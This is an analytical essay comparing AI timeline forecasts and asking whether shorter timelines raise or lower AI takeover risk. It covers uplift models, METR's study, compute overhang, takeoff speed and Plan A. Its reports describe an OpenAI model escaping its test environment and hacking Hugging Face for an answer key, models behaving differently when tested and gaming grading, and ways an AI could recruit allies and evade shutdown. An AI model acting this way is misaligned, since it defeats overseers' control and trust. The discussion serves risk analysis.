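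Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computation, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But the survey leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it covers OpenAI rather than Anthropic. He expects the true effect to be larger than the survey implies, though not by very much.

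### The AI Futures Project's uplift model

The AI Futures Project based its first model on METR's time horizons, but had trouble deciding which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, an AI system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) instead gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

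An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the model tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d is the doubling time, the wait is

T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes just under 15 months and arrives in November 2027.

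| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The uplift needed for an Automated Coder is the most speculative input, but raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the team's full model, delays the forecast arrival by less than four months. Today's uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. METR's study of developers found only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considered those figures too low because some developers who expected AI to speed up their work declined to take part.

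The doubling time is also based on impressions. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1 from each gives 0.25 and 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the later answers, Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to two researchers who thought growth was slower.

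In the full model, faster coding speeds up research, which improves the AI and makes coding faster still. The model also accounts for research taste and the computation needed for experiments and retraining. Each forecaster then used their own judgement to adjust the model's output, still assuming no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
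|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that methods based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. However, each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if a separate team had used each method.

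### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic led the team to change its forecasts sharply. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters consider a Superhuman AI Researcher likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would surpass AGI but might not be far enough ahead of the best humans to count as superintelligence. The team now urges pausing or slowing AI development.

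The team calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In their own model, a speedup that large by November 2026 had a probability of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

The team then tried several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
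| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speedup per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report, at a constant doubling time | Mid-2028 |

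The earliest date needs the most caution. The team ran its model many times with different inputs and kept the runs that matched the new observation. That observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the runs that matched it mostly had extreme inputs and predicted extremely fast progress. Filtering runs this way is right if the model's structure is right, but such an unlikely observation is also evidence that the structure is wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. The filtering accounts for neither possibility. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

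The methods are also not independent, since they draw heavily on METR's study or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's pace had really increased by a factor of 1.3, which would not surprise METR, and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI would have contributed a factor of about 1.23 (1.3^0.8). That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. Much of the revision therefore depends on where the true increase falls within METR's wide range.

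### How stable the forecasts have been

The team's revisions since it released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 show how much such forecasts change. At the time of the release, its model's forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the later Automated Coder, was December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
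|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland first pushed his date for automated coding back by about two years, then brought it forward by two. By November he expected a harder milestone two to three years sooner than he had expected the easier one in August. Kokotajlo's change is easier to compare, because in August he gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

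New data caused only part of these shifts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in the spring Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, mainly because of METR's new measurements. But he also lowered his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

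The team's comparison of reality with its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has been unstable too. In August, the team judged that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. By November, it estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These judgements seem to conflict, but both could be correct because they use different measures.

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. All three of the team's revisions since December 2025 have moved to earlier dates, so its forecasters may have been reacting too slowly. But three revisions are too few to show a pattern, especially when they rest on much of the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes many people who changed their minds after METR's study for reacting too slowly, since the companies had been describing a similar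 pace for months. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The medians have been unstable, but the ranges have changed less. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which still includes his November forecast. A reader who planned around his January 2030 median would have needed a new plan three months later, while one who planned for the whole range would only have needed to change how much weight to give each part of it.

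### Broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed experts have long disagreed, he says, so anyone who confidently picks a narrow range has to explain why so many of them are wrong. He also points to the forecasting site Metaculus, where over five years the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. The passage of time accounts for five years of that drop, and the other forty came from people changing their minds.

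A broad forecast can still put a lot of probability on the next few years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Someone who trusted them equally would estimate at least 35%. They would also have to take seriously a wait of another decade or more, because Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

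Strong new evidence should narrow the range, and Ord's advice does not require giving every expert's view the same weight for ever. People disagree about whether METR's study is that strong. Dwarkesh Patel, whose interview with Sutskever helped to popularise doubts about current models, would have said earlier this year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly next year. He changed his mind over three months, as he watched AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers and considered what it meant for AI research. METR's study is one of his main pieces of evidence.

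Tadepalli replies that the study concerns only AI's contribution to AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate that research, but they doubt that the resulting systems could quickly become superhuman at everything else, because companies would still have to collect data from other fields. METR found nothing at Anthropic that bears on this doubt. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has recently caught up in public tests, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR found at Anthropic. If automated research were already giving one company a decisive lead, its rivals should be falling behind.

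Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled how AI feeds back into AI research, also updated more on the first step than the second. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he moved strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating until superintelligence. The evidence from November therefore narrows the range of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher more than for superintelligence.

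### What an arrival date implies about the method

The date superintelligence arrives and the method that produces it are evidence about each other. If current methods can produce superintelligence, it could arrive as soon as companies have scaled and refined them enough. If someone first has to invent a different method, an early arrival is less likely, though still possible.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Start with a 50% chance that current methods suffice. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Out of 100 equally likely futures, we then get:

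| | Arrives before 2030 | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Current methods do not suffice | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

In 35 of 100 hypothetical futures, superintelligence arrives before 2030, and current methods suffice in 30 of those 35. An early arrival therefore raises the probability that current methods suffice from 50% to about 86%. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, the probability falls to 20 out of 65, or about 31%. Some probability remains because current methods could be sufficient but slow.

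The table also shows how a view about the method should change a forecast of the date. Someone who became certain that current methods suffice should raise the chance of arrival before 2030 from 35% to 60%, or lower it to 10% if they became certain that current methods do not. LeCun's and Sutton's arguments about missing abilities therefore matter for timelines, even though neither is mainly trying to forecast a date.

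The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If AI systems built with current methods could do AI research and quickly discover whatever was missing, the chance of an early arrival through a new method might be 30% instead. An early arrival would then raise the probability that current methods suffice to only 67%, and the absence of one would lower it to 36%. People who expect AI to automate AI research soon therefore have less reason to assume that an early superintelligence would resemble today's models.

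The AI Futures Project forecasts arrival dates by extending trends in current systems, so it largely assumes that those trends will not run into a limit that requires a different method. A forecast of an early date should therefore not be treated like an actual early arrival. Someone who became more confident in current methods because of the forecast would be counting its assumption as evidence. Observations such as the speed of research at Anthropic can support the assumption, but they should be counted only once, and not again because a forecast relies on them.

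A deliberate slowdown would also weaken the inference. The 60% applies only if companies go ahead as fast as they can. If governments halted development from 2027 to 2030, superintelligence would be unlikely to arrive in that period whichever method it needed. Its absence in 2030 would then be weak evidence about whether current methods were enough, so the probability that they were should stay near 50%.

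## The case that shorter timelines raise takeover risk

If companies fully automate AI research in 2027 instead of 2035, everyone trying to prevent a takeover has eight fewer years to prepare. Forethought thinks takeover risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines. One of its reasons is that a later takeoff would probably be slower, which is a separate dispute. Its other reasons concern what people could do with the extra time.

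### Research that more people cannot speed up

Some safety research has to happen in sequence. Researchers can't find out whether a method for detecting deception works on a new kind of model until someone has built the model, and they can't repair the method until they have seen how it fails. A simple formula shows why this limits what money can do:

T = S + W/n

Suppose a research programme has four years of steps that must follow one another, plus other work that would take one team six years but can be divided among teams. One team would need ten years, ten teams would need 4.6, and a hundred teams would still need slightly more than four. With three years left, no budget would be large enough to finish in time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many years of sequential steps alignment requires.

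Daniel Kokotajlo thinks developing superintelligence safely would take a lot of extra time. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he expects developers to change methods several times along the way, with several training runs for each method, and to have to stop, reassess and sometimes start over. Six stops of three months each would add up to eighteen months. A capable misaligned system might also hide its failures until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on the cycle of testing and fixing that works for most software. Some safety measures take time themselves. For example, a training run lasts longer if the safer method needs more computation.

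Using AI systems as researchers could shorten part of the time alignment needs. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than four days. Kokotajlo suspects that a decade would not be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers working at that speed could solve alignment in a few years. Developers would first have to establish that those systems were honest, and they would still have to wait for long training runs. Extra years may therefore be most valuable when AI can already do good research but is still weak enough to control.

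### A larger field that knows more

More time also lets the safety field grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Forethought considers a similar pace over the next 10 to 20 years not implausible. A field that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years.

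| Yearly growth | Size after 8 years | Total work over the 8 years, in units of the first year's work | Size after 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 19.8 | 55.5 |

At 10% growth, most of the additional work comes from having eight more years, and growth adds less than half as much. At 25%, growth adds more than the extra years do.

The field would also benefit from discoveries in other fields. Forethought expects useful progress in mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity, perhaps with help from AI systems like today's.

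Such growth is not guaranteed. Many people joined the field because AI was advancing quickly, and capable models gave them something to experiment on. If timelines are long because AI progress has stalled, recruitment and funding may stall too. The field would also grow far more slowly than AI companies' spending on computation. This is a serious problem for safety work that people must repeat for every new system, but not for a discovery that applies to models of any size.

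### Time for governments and the public

Before governments can restrain AI development, officials have to recognise the danger, legislatures have to pass laws, and rival countries have to agree on rules they can enforce. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the transition should take many years, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Some of the steps take a minimum amount of time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology to monitor data centres under a US-China treaty would take one to two years to prepare. Other work can begin before politicians are interested. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) already contains the full text of an example treaty, but acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty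 would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Negotiators would have to settle these objections even if the draft were good.

A longer timeline also gives people more time to learn from weaker systems. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez about an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, using previously unknown software flaws, and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. If superintelligence is ten years away, companies can redesign their tests after such an incident and governments can write rules about it, but if it is months away, it may arrive before investigators finish their report. Forethought adds that officials who have used AI for years may make better decisions, though AI-generated misinformation could make agreement harder. It only weakly expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.

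Experience with weak systems could also create false confidence. Paul Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Even ten years of good test results would offer little reassurance if the models had behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

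### Christiano's warning

Christiano now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He considers takeover roughly a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, but hopes the true risk is lower because governments may intervene.

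*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In a conversation published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors, which is when people would have the least time to check their work.

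His main short-term worry, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that companies are automating AI development. He thinks they would probably lose control at some point during a rapid acceleration, and that their methods of assessing risk may be too immature for them to notice. A government that did notice might still struggle to respond. In the lecture Gibbs covered, he said that an AI system could recruit human allies, turn people with conflicting goals against each other, and obscure who was responsible. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government abusing its power.

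Christiano also thinks weak security could make it impossible to slow down later. He claims that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a company stopped at a dangerous moment, an adversary that had stolen its methods could continue. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take months, possibly six to twelve. He says that he speaks as a private citizen and that few people share his view.

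He puts the chance of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. Without a slowdown, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his estimates imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence within a year would lead to a takeover (10% divided by one third).

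These figures estimate the danger of an imminent arrival but not of a later one. The reasons behind them are more informative. A company that needs a year to secure its models is much worse off if superintelligence is eight months away than if it is two years away, but moving the date from 2040 to 2048 would not affect that problem. On this part of his argument, the first year of delay reduces the risk far more than the tenth.

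### The call for a pause and Plan A

The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion in the same month, after forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that a misaligned one could build its own successors. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. They want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well.

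The agreement the AI Futures Project has in mind is Plan A, which it published in July as the scenario *AI 2040*. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies then resume training under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together. The companies publish their research methods but keep their model weights private.

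In the mid-2030s, developers pause AI progress at roughly the level of the best human experts. They keep the AI systems in secured data centres, have AI from rival companies monitor them, and use them for alignment research. If alignment remains unsolved, developers can extend the pause.

The authors prefer Plan A to a full halt to progress, which they call Plan S, because they think Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another race. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse, and hidden chips could eventually support a secret project, although they estimate that the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a dangerous acceleration. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, and a small group might eventually build superintelligence on hardware that nobody could monitor. They acknowledge that Plan S would be better if the agreement were stable and building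 stronger systems early did little for safety.

A collapse of Plan A would be dangerous too. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computation as before. The plan's remedy is to destroy the new chips if the deal fails, but this has to work when the two governments trust each other least. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily threaten the other's.

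Steven Byrnes predicts a much more efficient learning algorithm, for which a gaming chip would be enough. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter cited him to argue that limits on giant data centres would not prevent extinction if researchers could publish a method that ran on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the exchange of ideas between researchers. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but if Byrnes is right, controlling chips would delay superintelligence very little.

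### Whether people would use the extra years well

Institutions often ignore a danger until it is close. If governments pay attention only once AI is alarming, an extra eight years before that point helps them little. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. Patel introduces his discussion with Kokotajlo with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

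The value of a delay therefore depends on its cause. Under Plan A, two governments delay AI because they are already frightened, so they have a reason to use the extra time. If AI is late because the research turns out to be hard, many of the extra years may pass while most people think the sceptics were right.

If superintelligence arrives later, researchers could also spend the extra years working on the wrong systems. They have to guess how superintelligence might fail, and a month with a dangerous but contained system could teach them more than a year of theory. But much of the theoretical work has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to start early. Researchers can also study deception in existing models and use very small ones to develop methods for examining a network's internal workings.

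Early work loses much more of its value if developers change methods. If the alignment field's output grows 10% a year, eight years produce 11.4 times the first year's work. If a new kind of AI then makes half of that useless, 5.7 times the first year's work remains. This is less than the field would have produced with no growth and no change of method, but still more than it could produce in a year or two. Extra years therefore help alignment researchers most if developers spend them refining today's systems, and less if the delay exists because those systems had to be replaced.

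Returns may also diminish as the field grows. Suppose that takeover risk starts at 40% and that each doubling of the field removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Eight years of 10% annual growth is about 1.1 doublings and lowers the risk to about 36%, while eight years of 25% growth is about 2.6 doublings and lowers it to about 30%. If each doubling removed only a fiftieth of the remaining risk, the results would be about 39% and 38%. Growth rates alone are not enough to conclude that longer timelines are much safer, because the effect depends on how much each doubling achieves, which nobody has measured. Returns could even increase for a while if partial solutions to alignment fail and a complete one works.

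A very long delay would need a purpose beyond more research of the same kind. Another participant in the *AI 2040* discussion suggested using it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence within 30 years, and warned that smarter people might race to superintelligence faster.

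### Estimates of risk by arrival date

Comparing early and late arrivals directly would require estimates of takeover probability for several arrival dates. Forethought ranks short, medium and long timelines but gives no such estimates. One of its two authors estimates a related risk, that of a human coup in the United States, assuming that America dominates AI. He or she puts it at about 22% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 10% if by 2035 and 7% if by 2045. The author attributes the decline, most of which comes in the first eight years, to slower takeoffs and a better-prepared world. Forethought expects both to reduce the risk of AI takeover too. However, the figures are rough guesses, and they may not carry over to AI takeover, because a company's staff could hinder a human coup by refusing to help in ways that would not stop a misaligned AI.

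Christiano's figures are cumulative. His three-year estimate is higher than his one-year estimate partly because superintelligence is more likely to arrive within three years than within one, so the increase does not mean he considers later arrivals more dangerous.

Kokotajlo comes closest to comparing the risk from earlier and later arrival. He told Rodriguez that losing control of AI is more likely than not under current race conditions, in which he expects superintelligence within a few years. If governments carried out Plan A and superintelligence arrived around 2040, he would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he likened to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". But these estimates compare two policies that differ in much more than timing, since Plan A also includes inspections, published research methods and a long halt at human level. His 15% would not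 apply if superintelligence arrived in 2040 after fourteen years of secret competition without those protections. He and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

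## The case that shorter timelines lower takeover risk, and the dispute over takeoff speed

In February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to him "more amenable to coordination". He also thought they made a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less of a compute overhang (computing power not yet used for AI).

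Many people who fear a takeover agree with Altman that a slow takeoff is safer. They doubt that hurrying towards AGI would produce one.

### How an early start could buy a slower takeoff

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) worked out the argument that Altman had sketched. Neither Hadshar nor Lintz worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument's conclusion, but they found the case stronger than they had expected.

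People who argue that shorter timelines lower takeover risk want takeoff to be slow, meaning that it takes years, and continuous, meaning that AI's abilities never jump suddenly. A slow takeoff gives governments time to respond once the danger is obvious. Continuity matters because developers hope to use each generation of models to help align the next. A model may be able to help people check a slightly more capable successor, but not one far ahead of it.

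Hadshar and Lintz argue that such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and most openly supported safety work. Training also took so many chips that everyone knew who was doing it. These companies might agree to slow down at a dangerous moment, whereas a later agreement might have to include more companies, some Chinese and some less cautious. An early AGI would also have less spare computing power to expand into.

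Finally, they think a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they would be like. Governments usually regulate in response to events, and takeoff would produce events that could prompt regulation.

Hadshar and Lintz concede that if takeoff would be equally slow either way, a long timeline is safer, because people get just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. An early AGI reduces risk only if it makes takeoff long enough to compensate. Suppose AGI comes m months earlier, takeoff lasts g months longer as a result, and each month of takeoff is worth v months before it. The trade is worthwhile if

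v × g > m

If hurrying brings AGI two years earlier and lengthens takeoff from six months to twelve, a month of takeoff has to be worth more than four ordinary months for hurrying to lower takeover risk. If there is only an even chance that hurrying lengthens takeoff, the threshold rises to eight months.

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord thought the difference could be very large. They argued that safety researchers were hampered by not knowing what form AGI would take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also grow to match or exceed concern about climate change, and bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected competitors to have time to catch up, so the outcome would depend less on a single system.

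These were guesses, and the first has become weaker since 2014 because researchers can now experiment on language models. Scott Alexander discussed Altman's statement in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) and reported that alignment researchers told him they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. One of them said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The more researchers can learn from today's models, the less they gain by giving up time now to have more time during takeoff.

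Alexander also doubted that companies would carry out their side of the plan. If OpenAI had wanted society to adjust gradually, he argued, it would have released a model, waited until people had adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and then released another. Instead, it launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. The plan requires companies to speed up now and then become cautious when their products are most valuable.

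### Compute overhang

A delay could make takeoff faster. Suppose, for example, that AGI needs all the computing power that the largest AI company has today. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give for spending and for computation per dollar, the company's computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, so in three and a half years it will have about 100 times as much.

If a company discovers how to build AGI today, it will have barely enough computing power to run it, and will need three and a half years to get a hundred times more. If it makes the discovery three and a half years from now, it will already have that computing power, and can immediately divert it from other work to train a much larger system or run a hundred copies of the first one.

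The size of the overhang depends on the cause of the delay. If AGI is late because it needs a hundred times more computation than people expected, the company will be using all its machines when AGI arrives, and there will be no overhang. The overhang will be large if everyone has been waiting for a new idea, or if governments have banned large training runs while factories kept making chips. Steven Byrnes predicts the extreme case, in which one gaming chip is enough for a human-level system. If he is right, the world already has an enormous overhang, and it grows with every chip sold.

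Alexander describes a similar problem with algorithms. If people do little AI research now, they leave easy improvements for the first superhuman system to find, and it could use them to become far more capable on the same machines without anyone noticing. If people find those improvements first, the system would need more machines to improve further, and buying them is slow and easy to notice.

One objection is that if AGI arrived early, its developer could still buy much more computing power. Anthropic now spends on computation at about 90 times its 2023 rate. If AGI had arrived in 2023, its developer could have expanded at least as much, and probably sooner, because investors would have been keener to fund it. But the developer would have had to wait for new data centres and chips to be built. A developer can redirect machines it already owns within hours, and might be able to rent other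 companies' machines within weeks. Epoch AI has found that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computation. Altman's argument therefore works best if takeoff is so fast that only existing machines matter, which is not the kind of takeoff he hopes for.

Another objection concerns OpenAI's conduct. A year after Altman's statement, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to produce more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), Garrison Lovely did not expect him to raise that much, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would bring AGI sooner but also let it improve faster once it arrived, which would remove Altman's reason for thinking that an early AGI was safer.

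Altman could answer that chips in constant use for AI are not an overhang, because every expansion produces somewhat better models that people can get used to. That is a fair defence if AGI needs nearly all of those chips, but if a more efficient algorithm produces AGI, developers can run it on the machines they built for their customers. OpenAI now spends far more on computation than it did when Lovely made his objection, so the objection matters more now.

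### Why a late AGI might take off slowly

Forethought expects the opposite relation between arrival and takeoff: the later AI research is automated, the slower the takeoff that follows.

Its first reason is that AI can speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips, or expanding chip production, and developers will probably automate the fastest of these first. A company can copy better software to all its machines almost at once, but a better chip design has to be manufactured first, and expanding production requires new factories. If software improvements alone can drive a takeoff, it will probably start early and go fast. If they can't, it has to wait until AI can also run factories, and then it can go only as fast as people and robots can build.

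Ajeya Cotra describes the same contrast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make each year. On the fast view, AI first spends months improving its own software until it is vastly superhuman, then takes months or less to develop technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself that quickly until it has also automated the physical work behind it, so the transformation takes years and people outside the AI companies see it coming. Cotra notes that a slower takeoff probably also means a longer wait for automated science.

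Takeoff speed matters for takeover risk because it determines how much power a short lead gives. If a six-month lead in AI brings weapons a century ahead of everyone else's, whoever controls the leading system can dominate the world, and so can the system itself if nobody controls it.

Forethought's other reason is that AGI and superintelligence both take longer if each improvement in AI is harder, more expensive or more time-consuming to find. For example, if research is twice as hard at every stage, an AGI that we expected in four years arrives in eight, and a takeoff that would have lasted one year lasts two.

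The slower takeoff would make it easier to use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones, which Forethought thinks is the most workable way to prevent a takeover. The weaker models monitor the stronger ones' behaviour, help to train them, and strengthen important computer systems against attack. These methods become less effective if AI improves so fast that the trusted models are always far behind.

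### What the delay does to takeoff

The two sides disagree about whether the obstacle that delays AGI keeps slowing progress after AGI arrives. Forethought assumes it usually does, because research that is hard before AGI will probably still be hard afterwards. Altman's argument rests on the assumption that the obstacle disappears once someone finds the missing idea or a government lifts its ban, and the chips accumulated in the meantime are then ready for use.

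Both can be right, because Forethought is mainly describing what we should believe if we learn that AGI is late, while Altman is recommending a policy. A late arrival is evidence that research is hard, and hard research slows takeoff. But a government that delays AGI does not make the research harder. If it banned large training runs for five years while chips kept getting cheaper, takeoff after the ban would probably be faster than without one, even if late takeoffs are slower on average. Delaying AGI safely therefore requires dealing with the chips as well, as Plan A tries to do.

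How much a stock of idle chips would speed up takeoff depends on how much AI researchers need them for experiments. Under Cotra's square-root formula for algorithmic progress, if AI increases labour a hundredfold and computation stays the same, algorithms improve ten times as fast. If the idle chips also allow a hundred times as many experiments, algorithms improve a hundred times as fast. So on her assumption, an overhang of chips makes takeoff much faster, but progress would still be fast without one.

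Recent experience also suggests that progress can be fast even when chips are scarce. AI companies have bought chips as fast as they could since 2023, so they have probably left little computing power idle. Yet Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, according to METR's figures. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) wrote that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Progress has been fairly continuous, as Hadshar and Lintz hoped, but it is speeding up.

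### Whether developers can coordinate

Altman also wanted AGI early because he thought companies could coordinate more easily then. He was writing in 2023, so we can check whether coordination has become harder as of 2026.

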